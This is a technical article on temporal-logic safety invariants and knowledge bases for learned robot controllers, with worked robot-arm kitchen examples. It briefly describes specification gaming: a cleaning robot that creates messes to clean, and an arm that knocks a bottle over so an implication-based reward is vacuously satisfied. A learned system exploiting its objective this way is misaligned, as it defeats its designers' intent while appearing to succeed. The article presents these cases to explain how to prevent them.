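# Safety invariants for learned robot controllers: temporal-logic constraints and knowledge bases

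## Learned controllers, trajectories and temporal logic

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment while a system runs. For a robot arm, the condition might be that the gripper stays out of a certain region or never squeezes harder than some limit. Engineers write such conditions in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how a system changes over time, and have checked software against them for decades. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. It learns its behaviour through trial and error or from recorded demonstrations, so there is no hand-written program to inspect. Since the mid-2010s, roboticists have added temporal-logic requirements to these controllers, sometimes together with a knowledge base, a set of formulas about the robot and its surroundings that are each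 meant to hold at all times.

A robot arm grilling a sausage must pick it up, lay it on the grill, wait five minutes and move it to a bun, without the arm ever hitting the grill. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) trained an arm to do roughly this in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. Rewarding the arm only for a finished hot dog does not keep it off the grill, because training maximises the reward and this reward does not penalise collisions.

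### What reinforcement learning maximises

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that the controller can take into account at one moment. For the sausage task it consisted of 45 numbers: the position and orientation of the gripper, how far it was open, the angle of the grill's switch, an object detector's estimate of whether a hot dog was ready to serve, and the positions and orientations of the grill, the ketchup and three plates. An action is what the robot does next, here the speeds at which the gripper moves, turns and opens or closes. The controller, which most papers call the policy, picks an action in each state. Each action leads to a new state, and the learning algorithm receives a reward, a single number computed with a formula that the designer chose. One complete run is an episode, the maximum number of steps in it is the horizon (500 for the cooking task),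 and the sequence of states in it is a trajectory.

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning is the search for a good controller when the transition function is not given. A good controller maximises the expected sum of r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over the steps t = 0, …, T − 1, where T is the horizon.

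Suppose the designer gives one point when the sausage lies in the bun and nothing otherwise. A trajectory that scrapes along the grill and ends in the bun earns the same point as one that gets there without scraping. If the scraping route is shorter and so finishes within the horizon more often, it has the higher expected reward, and training will favour it.

The natural fix is to penalize contact, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) used a reward of this type as a baseline for a simulated three-joint arm, giving 5 points for each step close to the goal and subtracting 2 for each step inside an obstacle. With these values, a path that spends five steps inside the obstacle loses 10 points but gains 15 if it reaches the goal three steps sooner. A larger penalty makes the shortcut less attractive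 without ruling it out. Because the objective is an average over runs, a collision in one run out of a thousand barely changes it unless the penalty is enormous.

Rewards can also go wrong in ways the designer did not foresee. The same 2016 paper repeats an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which an office-cleaning robot is rewarded for each mess it clears up and learns to make messes to clean up. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bastani and Jayaraman say that designing rewards by hand is error prone for similar reasons. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, extend the criticism to demonstrations, from which a controller can learn too narrowly.

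There is recent evidence that task success is a poor measure of safety. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks and scored safety separately from success. These models are large pretrained controllers that turn camera images and a worded instruction into robot actions. Of the runs that completed the task, 6 to 21 per cent broke the safety requirement. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their controllers on demonstrations and not on a reward, so the result is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

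### Why learning involves bad actions

Even with a perfect reward, the learning algorithm starts without the transition function, so it has to have the robot take an action to find out where it leads. For example, the algorithm learns nothing from a penalty for touching the grill until the arm has touched it.

In their 2019 simulations, Li and colleagues ran a comparison without enforcing the safety requirements. Whenever an arm broke a requirement, they ended the episode and gave a final penalty that grew with the depth of the violation. The violations became shallower as training went on, so the arms were learning to keep away from the forbidden regions, but they learned this by entering those regions first, which wastes only time in a simulator.

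Trial and error on a physical robot can damage equipment, so experimenters plan around it. When Li and colleagues taught a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster in 2016, they removed the toaster during training. The arm could then pass through the space where the toaster would later stand, but it received a penalty that rose towards the middle of that space. The table stayed in place, and a new run began each time the arm hit it. Training took 80 rounds of ten runs, with each run lasting about six seconds. Removing the obstacle is sensible when it is a toaster, but it is hard to see how one would do the same with a person.

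### The temporal operators

A reward function scores one transition at a time, but many requirements on the arm concern the order of events. For example, the gripper may open only after the sausage has reached the grill. A reward function cannot express this rule unless the state records whether that has happened. Temporal logic formulas describe whole trajectories, so they can express the rule directly.

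Its raw material is the predicate, a statement about a single state that is true or false, such as "the gripper is more than 5 cm from the grill". The ordinary connectives join predicates together: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (if … then). Temporal operators then relate the present step of a trajectory to later ones. With p and q standing for any two formulas:

- Next, X p: p is true at the following step. "One step from now the gripper is closed."
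- Eventually, F p: p is true now or at some later step. "At some point the sausage lies on the grill."
- Always, G p: p is true now and at every later step. "The gripper never comes within 5 cm of the grill's lid."
- Until, p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that one. "The gripper stays closed until the sausage is over the grill, and the sausage does get there."
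- Weak until, p W q: the same, except that q may also never come true, provided that p then holds throughout. "The gripper stays closed for as long as the sausage is not over the grill."

Some of these operators can be defined from others. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, take only next and until (U) as basic. "Eventually p" (F p) is then "true U p", and "always p" (G p) is "¬F ¬p", which means that p never fails. "p weak until q" is shorthand for (p U q) ∨ G p.

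The difference between until and weak until matters for safety. If the arm stops halfway to the grill with the sausage in its closed gripper and never moves again, it violates the until requirement, under which the sausage must eventually arrive, but satisfies the weak until requirement, under which it need not. Stopping is often the safest thing an arm can do, so a safety rule should usually permit it. Peng and colleagues build all their safety requirements from always and weak until.

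Small formulas combine into descriptions of whole tasks. A kitchen robot's job might be G ¬spill ∧ F cooked, which is the pasta example that Alur and colleagues give in words. The toaster task from 2016 was longer:

G ¬(table ∨ toaster) ∧ F slot ∧ (closed U slot) ∧ G (slot ⇒ X G open)

Here "table", "toaster" and "slot" are true when the gripper is inside the corresponding box in space, and "closed" and "open" describe the gripper. From left to right, the clauses require that the gripper never enters the table's or the toaster's region, that it reaches the slot at some point, that it stays closed until then, and that it stays open from the step after it reaches the slot. The first clause is a safety invariant because it has the form G p, where p is a statement about a single state. The other clauses describe the task. A trajectory has to satisfy every clause, so the formula doesn't assign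 relative weights to avoiding collisions and delivering the bread.

### Four logics that share these operators

Robotics papers use several temporal logics, and the same written formula can mean different things in different logics. The logics differ in what kind of trajectory a formula applies to, what its smallest parts are, and whether its operators have deadlines.

| Logic | Applies to | Smallest parts | Time bounds on operators |
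|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | infinite sequences of steps | true-or-false propositions | none |
| LTL on finite traces (LTLf) | finite sequences of steps | true-or-false propositions | none |
| Truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) | finite sequences of steps | measured quantities compared with thresholds | not required |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | signals in continuous time | measured quantities compared with thresholds | an interval, possibly unbounded |

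LTL is the oldest of the four. It began as a language for concurrent programs, many of which are supposed to run forever, and it suits robots with open-ended duties. Tumova and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot patrolling a building. The formula G F kitchen means that at every point a visit to the kitchen is still to come, so the robot keeps returning there forever.

To apply LTL to a moving robot, one has to divide its continuous motion into steps, which can be done in more than one way. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever the set of true propositions changes, for instance when the robot crosses from one room into another. In their patrol example, G (kitchen ⇒ X room) therefore requires the robot to go to the meeting room directly after each visit to the kitchen. If the steps were clock ticks, the same formula would require the robot to be in the meeting room one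 tick after any tick in the kitchen. Learned controllers act at fixed intervals, so for them X ("next") normally means the next tick.

Training episodes and cooking tasks end, however. LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL but applies it to runs with a last step. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi worked out how this changes the meaning of familiar formulas. "Next p" is always false at the last step because there is no next step. G F p, the patrol formula, means only that p is true at the last step, since F p must hold there too and no later steps remain. F G p means the same thing. A designer who writes "always eventually return to the home position" for a 500-step episode has therefore only required the arm to be at home when the episode ends.

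On a finite run, "always" means at every step until the run ends. If an episode ends at step 500, an arm that would hit the grill at step 501 still satisfies "always clear of the grill", although the same motion would violate the formula over an infinite run. A good record over finite episodes is therefore weaker evidence than the word "always" suggests, especially if the episodes are short.

Li and colleagues introduced TLTL in 2016 for reinforcement learning. Like LTLf, it applies to finite runs, but its smallest parts have the form f(s) < c, meaning that a quantity computed from the state, such as a distance or a gripper opening, is below a constant. LTLf propositions can also be derived from measurements, as Peng and colleagues do from the state of their simulator, but LTLf then uses only the true or false result. TLTL also uses the number itself to compute the robustness of a trajectory,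 a measure of how far it is from violating or satisfying the formula.

STL, which is older, also does this. Maler and Ničković, who introduced it, were interested in electronic circuits. One of their examples requires a signal x to stay below 6 in absolute value at all times. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Such time bounds appear in STL as intervals on the operators. With time in seconds, "the sausage stays on the grill for the next five minutes" is G with the interval [0, 300]. The 2019 sausage recipe, written in TLTL, instead used a predicate that becomes true once enough time has passed.

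The 2016 paper argued against using STL because it required a time bound on every operator. For a robot that has to put a beer in the fridge, a designer would need to guess how long it should take to open the door, place the bottle and close the door, and a bad guess could rule out a controller that does the job well. That objection no longer applies, at least to STL as Tumova and colleagues define it in 2026, where the interval may run from zero to infinity and can then be left out. The 2019 paper's objection has held up better. STL has no corresponding automaton, a finite graph that tracks progress through a task, and its robustness can be computed only from the complete trajectory, so a reward based on it arrives only when the episode is over. Tumova and colleagues similarly write that questions about whether a system can satisfy a formula are generally decidable with graph methods for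 LTL, but generally not for STL.

A formula in any of these logics separates acceptable trajectories from unacceptable ones, but writing it down does not change what the arm does. The system must apply it during training, to each action before the robot carries it out, or in a check of the finished run.

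## What an "always" requirement says

The simplest safety rule in these logics is G p, which is true of a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … exactly when the predicate p is true in every state sₜ. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, call such a requirement an invariant. Their definition allows p to combine simpler predicates with "and", "or" and "not", but not to contain temporal operators, so whether p is true in a state depends on that state alone.

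"The gripper stays more than 5 cm from the grill" is therefore a safety invariant. The toaster clause G (slot ⇒ X G open) also begins with G, but it is not a safety invariant because whether "slot ⇒ X G open" holds at one step depends on later steps. A list of invariants can be combined into one, since G p ∧ G q is true of the same trajectories as G (p ∧ q).

A controller satisfies an invariant if every trajectory it can produce satisfies it. This holds if p is true in every state where the robot can start and no step leads from a reachable state where p is true to one where p is false. For systems with finitely many states, Baier and Katoen give an algorithm that visits every reachable state and tests p there. Its running time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions, and if it finds a state where p is false, it returns a path to that state. A robot arm's state consists of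 continuous quantities, so there are infinitely many states to visit.

### Ordering rules

In one group of household tasks, Peng and colleagues require a container to stay on the table until its lid is on, written (on table) W (lid on), where W is "weak until". Suppose a robot fits the lid and lifts the container, and the lid then slips off and lands back on the table. The robot has kept the rule, because weak until requires nothing further once the lid has been on. A second robot that lifts the container without ever fitting the lid breaks the rule. Both robots end up in the same state, holding an open container with the lid on the table. Any predicate on that state has the same value in both cases, so the rule is not an invariant.

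A designer who wants to forbid both outcomes can write the stricter invariant G (on table ∨ lid on). To keep the original rule, the designer can add a memory variable m to the state. It starts false, becomes true as soon as the lid is on, and stays true. The rule is now G (on table ∨ m), an invariant over the enlarged state. The same method works for any rule of the form "not C until A". For example, Li and colleagues gave their serving robot the rule that it must not serve until it has detected a hot dog and a customer. If m records whether A has happened, such a rule becomes G (C ⇒ m).

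### Bad prefixes

Any violation of an invariant or an ordering rule happens at a definite step, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix as a finite sequence of states that cannot be extended into a trajectory satisfying the requirement. A requirement is a safety requirement if every trajectory that violates it begins with a bad prefix.

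The bad prefixes of G p are all the finite sequences that contain a state where p is false, and the shortest ones end at the first such state. For the lid rule, the shortest bad prefixes end when the container leaves the table before its lid has been on. The toaster clause is also a safety requirement, and its shortest bad prefixes end at the first step where the gripper is not open after a visit to the slot.

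Kupferman and Vardi repeat a quick test by Sistla that often makes this case-by-case reasoning unnecessary. One moves every "not" inwards until it is directly in front of a predicate. If the only temporal operators left are G and X, the formula is a safety requirement. The toaster clause becomes G (¬slot ∨ X G open), so it is a safety requirement.

A finite recording is therefore enough to prove that a robot has broken a safety requirement. Peng and colleagues limited themselves to G and W for this reason. Their monitor, a program that reads the trajectory step by step without intervening, can then report each violation at the step where it occurs.

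"No continuation" covers every possible sequence of states, including those the robot could not physically carry out. An arm that is 6 cm from the grill and moving too fast to stop has therefore not yet produced a bad prefix for the 5 cm rule, even though it is about to break the rule. Shields are meant to intervene before the arm reaches such a state.

The memory trick extends to every safety requirement in LTL. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) restates an older theorem that an LTL requirement is a safety requirement exactly when it can be written as G α, where α refers only to the present and the past. "If C is happening, A has happened" is such an α. Kupferman and Vardi do the same with an automaton that reads the trajectory and enters a special state after a bad prefix. The requirement then becomes the invariant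 "the automaton is not in that state".

An automaton that recognises every bad prefix may need a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. Kupferman and Vardi give a smaller automaton for the formulas they expect people to write in practice, which recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating trajectory. The automaton for G p needs only two states, one for "no violation so far" and one for "violation".

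### Requirements that something must happen

"Eventually serve the hot dog", or F served, has no bad prefixes. An arm that has been idle for an hour could still serve in the next minute, so no finite recording can prove a violation. This makes it a liveness requirement, meaning that every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness for concurrent programs in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness this formal definition.

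Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. A recording of 500 steps without a serving is a bad prefix for "serve within 500 steps", so this is formally a safety requirement, even though a late hot dog isn't dangerous. The formal term concerns when a violation becomes certain, not how much harm it does.

Some requirements belong to neither class. One is "closed U slot" from the toaster task, which splits into (closed W slot) ∧ F slot, an ordering rule and a liveness requirement. Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement P on infinite trajectories splits in this way. Their proof uses topology, but the construction is simple enough to state directly:

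- The safety part S contains every trajectory that has no bad prefix for P.
- The liveness part L contains every trajectory that satisfies P, and also every trajectory that has a bad prefix for P.

A trajectory that satisfies P is in both S and L. A trajectory in both sets has no bad prefix, so it can only be in L because it satisfies P. S and L together are therefore equivalent to P. L is a liveness requirement because every finite sequence of states has a continuation in L. If the sequence is a bad prefix, all its continuations are in L; otherwise, at least one continuation satisfies P and is therefore in L.

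The theorem lets engineers treat the two parts with different methods. For example, *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) extracts from the task formula a condition that must stay true at each stage and a set of goals that lead to the next stage. Its learning algorithm pursues the goals while treating the condition as a constraint. But the theorem does not guarantee that a particular robot can satisfy both parts. A 5 cm exclusion zone around the entire grill, for instance, would stop the arm from ever turning the grill on.

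### Robustness

True or false is a coarse verdict for a physical quantity such as distance. If p has the form f(s) > c, the difference f(s) − c is the margin by which a state satisfies p, and it is negative if the state violates p. The robustness of "eventually p" is the largest margin along the trajectory, because one good state is enough. The robustness of "always p" is the smallest, because one bad state is enough to break the rule:

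ρ(G p) = minₜ (f(sₜ) − c)

Take the rule that the gripper stays more than 0.05 m from the grill and a trajectory with four states.

| Step | Distance to grill (m) | Margin (m) | Smallest margin so far (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The robustness is −0.01 m, so the arm broke the rule by 1 cm, although it never touched the grill. Moving back to 9 cm at the last step doesn't help, because a running minimum cannot rise. Once the trajectory has a bad prefix, here after step 2, its robustness can still get worse but must stay negative. The average margin is almost +0.09 m, so a check based on averages would have passed this trajectory.

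Manganaris and colleagues use the minimum for a similar reason. Learning methods with safety constraints usually limit the expected sum of future costs. That sum is hard to predict over long runs, and a strict safety rule depends only on whether the trajectory ever becomes unsafe. They therefore constrain the expected minimum of the robustness over time. This expectation still averages over runs, so it can be positive even when some runs are unsafe. If 99 runs keep a margin of 2 cm and one exceeds the limit by 50 cm, the expected minimum is about 1.5 cm.

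The minimum also ignores how long a violation lasts. An arm that dips 1 cm into the forbidden zone for a single step has the same robustness as one that stays at that depth for a hundred steps, though the difference may matter near a hot grill. Robustness can also depend on the choice of units when two rules are joined by "and", because the result is the smaller of their two values. If the clearance margin is 0.04 m and the grip-force margin is 3 newtons, the result is 0.04, the clearance margin. If clearance is measured in millimetres, its margin is 40 and the result is 3, the force margin. The sign is reliable either way, but the size means little unless the designer has put the quantities on a common scale.

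### Hard cases

A robot that never moves satisfies most invariants, because an arm parked in mid-air will not hit, drop or spill anything. An exception is "the sausage never burns" when the sausage is already on the grill. Changing the predicate does not rule out inaction, because the idle arm really is clear of the grill. Adding F served ("eventually served") to the formula makes permanent idleness a violation, but no finite recording can prove that violation. Adding a deadline makes it provable, but requires guessing again how long the job should take.

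Peng and colleagues labelled a run "vacuous-safe" if the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task, rather than addressing idleness in their safety rules. Such runs made up much of the apparent safety of the controllers they had not fine-tuned. Using a separate label seems better because "safe" keeps its ordinary meaning, but touch is a weak test of activity, since a robot that brushes against a cup and then freezes doesn't count as idle.

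Violations can also happen between the states the formula covers. An arm moving at 1 m/s and sampled ten times a second travels 10 cm from one state to the next. If it is 6 cm from the grill in two successive states, it may have moved 5 cm closer and back in between, coming within 1 cm. G p for a threshold of 5 cm is still true of the sampled trajectory.

Here a better predicate does repair the rule, provided the arm's speed has a known limit. At any instant the arm is at most 0.05 seconds from the nearest sample, and so within 5 cm of its position at that sample. Requiring a clearance of 10 cm at every sample therefore guarantees 5 cm at all times. With a hundred samples a second, 5.5 cm would be enough. The speed limit has to apply to whichever part of the arm is closest to the grill, and if the obstacle can move, its speed has to be added. Errors in the measured distance require a still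 wider margin. A wide margin may be impossible to keep when the arm has to take a sausage off the grill, but moving more slowly or sampling faster reduces the margin needed. A rule written in signal temporal logic covers every instant, as intended, but a program that checks it from samples needs the same margin.

On a finite run, "always" covers only the steps up to the end of the episode. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) uses an alternative reading of LTLf, due to De Giacomo and colleagues, in which a formula must be true of every non-empty beginning of a run, not just the complete run. This reading can express all the safety requirements of LTL, for both finite and infinite runs. Under the standard reading, G F home requires the arm to be at home only at the end of a finite run. Under the alternative reading, the arm must be at home at every step, because every step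 is the last step of some beginning. The meaning of G p stays the same on finite runs, because a run that satisfies G p also satisfies it on each of its beginnings.

A 500-step recording gives no evidence about step 501 under any semantics, but a designer can also require the arm to be stationary at the last step. Alpern and Schneider treat a finished program as one that repeats its last state for ever, which is a fair description of an arm at rest. If the arm satisfies G p over the recording and ends stationary, it will continue to satisfy G p as long as its brakes hold and nothing moves towards it. The formula does not cover those two conditions, so they remain assumptions.

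The last difficulty is that some things worth protecting are hard to measure. Li and colleagues mention that squeezing a sausage too hard can damage it, but nothing in their robots' state records damage. The formula G ¬damaged is therefore useless until someone replaces "damaged" with something measurable. The obvious choice is grip force, which gives G (force < limit). But their state doesn't include force either, only how far the gripper is open, so a rule using that state would have to forbid closing the gripper below some width. Someone then has to find the right limit by testing sausages, and a cooked one may tolerate less than a raw one. If a force limit is too low, the arm drops the sausage. Limiting force also doesn't prevent other damage, such as burning.

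Peng and colleagues had to make many choices of this sort. In their tests, an object counts as intact if it has not fallen to the floor and is still roughly upright. They allow a tilt of up to 45 degrees in some tasks, 30 in others, and 15 for containers of liquid. A spill occurs when more than 15 per cent of the simulated liquid particles leave the container, so losing a tenth of the water would not count. None of their predicates measures grip force, so a cup cracked by the gripper would count as intact if it stayed upright and off the floor.

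Temporal operators combine the truth values of predicates but cannot correct them. If the force limit is wrong, a trajectory can have a robustness of +2 newtons and still crush the sausage. The only remedy is a better predicate, which has to be found by experiment.

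## Knowledge bases: facts about the world and rules for the robot

Some statements about a kitchen robot apply to every recipe. For example, the gripper cannot be open and closed at once, and the arm should keep off the grill. Li and colleagues put these statements in a knowledge base that a designer can join to any task, so they don't have to be repeated in each task formula.

Their knowledge base K is a set of formulas ψ₀, ψ₁, …, ψₖ. Each one describes a single state and contains no temporal operators. They turn the set into one temporal formula by requiring all its members at every step:

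φ_K = G (ψ₀ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₖ)

Every entry is therefore a safety invariant. The robot has to produce a trajectory that satisfies φ_task ∧ φ_K, where φ_task describes the job. The definition also includes the assumption that φ_K has positive robustness on every trajectory, so no trajectory violates the knowledge base.

Taken literally, this assumption means that K rules out no trajectories. If all trajectories satisfy φ_K, then exactly the same trajectories satisfy φ_task ∧ φ_K as satisfy φ_task alone. But Li and colleagues also say that a knowledge base can include obstacle avoidance, which is meant to rule out certain trajectories.

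### Facts and rules

Their two worked examples show where the trouble comes from. One is "the gripper cannot be both open and closed at the same time". Their system represents the gripper's opening as a single number between 0 (fully open) and 1 (fully closed). If "open" means a value below 0.1 and "closed" means a value above 0.9, no number is both, so the statement is a fact that holds whatever the controller does, even early in training when its actions are nearly random.

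The other example, "the system state must remain in the safe region", is a rule rather than a fact about the world, so it holds only if something enforces it. In Li and colleagues' system, a control barrier function enforces it by correcting the controller's actions. The arms they trained without enforcement did enter forbidden regions, so the assumption about K was false for those trajectories.

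The entries G ¬(open ∧ closed) and G safe have the same form, and the definition of K does not distinguish facts about the world from rules for the robot. A practical test for a fact is whether it would stay true if the controller chose its actions at random. Li and colleagues also mention "you cannot pick up an object if you are already holding one", which is a fact if the gripper is too small for two objects but a rule if it could pinch two plates together. "The grill stays where it is" may also be a rule, because a flailing arm might push the grill.

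### Removing an impossible route to success

Facts are still useful, because they simplify the task's automaton. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for grasping an object. In words, the gripper must eventually reach the goal pose while open, it must eventually close, and it must not close before it has reached the goal pose while open. With "at" for "the gripper is at the goal pose", this becomes:

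F (at ∧ open) ∧ F closed ∧ (¬closed U (at ∧ open))

The automaton starts in a state q₀. It moves to q₁ once the open gripper has reached the goal, and to the success state q_f once the gripper has then closed. There is also a trap state, from which the formula can no longer be satisfied. Each edge carries a guard, a condition on the robot's current state that must be true for the automaton to take that edge. From q₀ there are four cases:

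| Condition in the current state | Next automaton state without K | With K |
|---|---|---|
| at the goal, open, not closed | q₁ | q₁ |
| at the goal, open and closed | q_f (success) | trap |
| closed, but not both open and at the goal | trap | trap |
| not closed, and not both open and at the goal | q₀ | q₀ |

The second row is strange because a single state satisfies all three clauses if the gripper counts as open and closed at once. "At the goal and open" and "closed" are both true in that state, and the until clause has no earlier steps to check. The automaton therefore has an edge straight from start to success, which a robot could take without grasping anything.

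Adding G ¬(open ∧ closed) gives that edge the guard at ∧ open ∧ closed ∧ ¬(open ∧ closed). This is a contradiction, so the edge disappears. The safe-region rule instead adds "safe" to the guard of every remaining edge that does not lead to the trap, and leaving the safe region now sends the automaton to the trap from either q₀ or q₁.

Li and colleagues compute the reward from the edges leading out of the current automaton state, so an impossible edge adds a useless term. The grasping task has only one impossible edge, but a task with many conditions can have more. The knowledge base therefore helped more in their experiments with serving, which branches, than with cooking, which is nearly a straight sequence of steps.

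### Checking the task before training

Joining K to the task also lets a designer check for contradictions between them before spending hours on training. Li and colleagues run model-checking software on φ_task ∧ φ_K. If the automaton for this combined formula has no path from its start to a success state, no trajectory satisfies both formulas, and the designer has to change one of them.

This check treats predicates as symbols, so it finds only contradictions that follow from the formulas it is given, including the facts in the knowledge base K. The 5 cm exclusion zone around the entire grill prevents the robot from turning the grill on, but G clear ∧ F grill_on contains no contradiction because the formula doesn't relate the switch to the gripper's position. The software reports the conflict only if the task includes F turning, where "turning" means that the gripper is moving the switch,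 and K contains the fact "turning ⇒ ¬clear".

Even a formula free of contradictions may ask for something the robot cannot bring about. The serving task was to serve eventually, but not before detecting both a hot dog and a customer:

F served ∧ (¬served U (hotdog ∧ customer))

This formula is satisfiable because a trajectory in which a customer walks up and the robot serves them satisfies it. A formula is realizable if some controller satisfies it however the surroundings behave. This one is not realizable, because no controller can satisfy it if no customer ever comes.

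Li and colleagues label each predicate as actionable or nonactionable. A predicate is actionable if the robot can raise its robustness through its own actions. They leave nonactionable predicates, such as "there is a customer", out of the reward, and they reward the robot for keeping still when the next step depends only on such predicates. The formula is still violated if the episode ends without a customer, even though waiting was sensible.

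*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test realizability for a restricted class of LTL formulas. The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. Safety constraints determine which moves each player may make, and goals determine who wins. The algorithm computes the states from which the robot can win whatever the environment does. If the starting state is not among them, the formula is unrealizable, and the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of playing that defeats every controller. For the hot dog stand, the counterstrategy is to send no customers. The method needs a finite model of the world, such as a list of regions and skills, so it does not apply directly to an arm with 45 continuous state variables.

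Li and colleagues' definition of K rules out the obvious remedy, an assumption that customers keep coming (G F customer), because entries in K cannot contain temporal operators. Even if they could, joining the assumption to the task with "and" would not help, since the robot would then have to make customers appear.

### When a fact turns out to be false

Suppose a gripper has one switch that trips when it is fully open and another that trips when it is fully closed. If the "closed" switch sticks in the tripped position, both predicates are true whenever the gripper is fully open. The gripper itself is fine, but the formula is evaluated on the sensor readings.

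Without K, this reading at the goal pose would take the grasping automaton directly to success with nothing in the gripper. If φ_K and φ_task are joined by conjunction, the run counts as a violation from that step on, even if the arm then grasps the sausage correctly. The alternative, φ_K ⇒ φ_task, requires the task only if the knowledge base holds.

| Knowledge base holds? | Task done? | φ_K ∧ φ_task | φ_K ⇒ φ_task |
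|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | satisfied | satisfied |
| yes | no | violated | violated |
| no | yes | violated | satisfied |
| no | no | violated | satisfied |

The conjunction and the implication agree as long as the knowledge base holds, so the choice between them makes no difference under Li and colleagues' assumption. Once a fact fails, for example because a switch is broken, the conjunction is false even if the robot did nothing wrong. In training, this would add penalties that no behaviour could avoid, but it does reveal the fault. The implication becomes vacuously true and stays true whatever the arm does next.

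If the software deletes the impossible combination instead of sending it to the trap state, no guard is true when the faulty reading arrives, and the automaton has no defined next state. A designer should therefore test what happens on readings that K declares impossible.

For rules, the implication is much worse. An arm that leaves the safe region makes φ_K false and so satisfies φ_K ⇒ φ_task without touching a sausage. Robustness makes the incentive explicit. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", and the robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two values, so

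ρ(A ⇒ B) = max(−ρ(A), ρ(B))

Suppose A is the condition that the ketchup bottle never tilts by more than 15 degrees. If the arm knocks it flat, the robustness ρ(A) is 15 − 90 = −75, and the robustness of the implication is at least 75. A reward based on this number would encourage the arm to knock the bottle over.

Facts and rules therefore belong on different sides of the arrow:

facts ⇒ (rules ∧ task)

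### Assumptions and guarantees

Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a formula, uses this arrangement, with assumptions about the environment on the left and guarantees about the robot on the right. If the robot can obtain a hot dog, adding G F customer to the left side makes the formula for the hot dog stand realizable.

Separating the two sides does not remove the loophole. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare it to a football coach who promises to win if no player on the team gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. Similarly, if a kitchen robot arm's guarantees all assume that the ketchup bottle is upright, the arm can knock the bottle over and no longer have to meet any of them.

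They also give an example without sabotage. An air traffic system has to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the implication is satisfied for good, and the system may stop serving planes. Although the implication doesn't require it, Bloem and colleagues argue that a good system should meet its guarantees as well as it can after an assumption fails, keep trying when success depends on luck, and avoid pushing the environment into breaking the assumptions.

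Robotics papers often use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, which Tumova and colleagues say is appealing because it avoids building the large automaton that full LTL needs. Each side of a GR(1) formula combines initial conditions, constraints that hold at every step, and goals that recur forever. Unlike the entries of K, these constraints can compare one state with the next. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a mobile robot carries a cup between two tables, and one of their assumptions is that the cup becomes full or empty only while it is on a table. Their full specification also includes a fact much like the one about the gripper, that an object cannot be in two places at once.

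The arrow is stricter in GR(1) synthesis than in ordinary logic. The robot must keep its step-by-step guarantees at least until the environment breaks a step-by-step assumption. An arm therefore cannot leave the safe region now on the grounds that the bottle will fall later. But as Bloem and colleagues point out, a system can still force the environment to break an assumption, provided the system breaks no step-by-step guarantee beforehand. If no rule protects the bottle, the arm may knock it over and then leave the safe region.

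Designers can check in advance for assumptions that the robot itself could break. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption however the system behaves. The assumption "the bottle stays upright" fails this test if the arm is strong enough to tip the bottle. Adding a rule against hitting the bottle fixes this. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes tools that find superfluous assumptions and the positions from which a system can falsify its assumptions.

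Other assumptions fail for reasons unrelated to the robot's actions. In Meng and colleagues' example, the cup becomes empty while the robot carries it, and the robot's planned route leads through a region where empty cups are forbidden. Their system prompts a language model to propose new skills, such as a route back to the loading area, where the robot can put the cup down and wait for a refill. The system then formally checks whether the specification is realizable with the new skill. If it is not, the system gives the counterstrategy to the language model as feedback. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) searched for new skills without a language model, after relaxing the broken assumption to allow what the robot had observed.

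Relaxing an assumption can make the remaining guarantees impossible to meet, and then a guarantee has to be dropped too. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses how to choose among several workable repairs, based on whether each keeps the critical guarantees and the original intent. For a robot arm, this means marking the rules that no repair may weaken. If an assumption fails, a repair may allow a late hot dog but not a collision with a person.

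### Where the entries come from

Li and colleagues' knowledge base consists of formulas over a fixed set of predicates. Writing these by hand is manageable for two arms and one grill, but someone has to think of every relevant fact. Software can generate some of the routine formulas. Meng and colleagues note that a list of regions and robot skills determines many constraints, such as which regions are connected, so the user needs to write only the part specific to the task.

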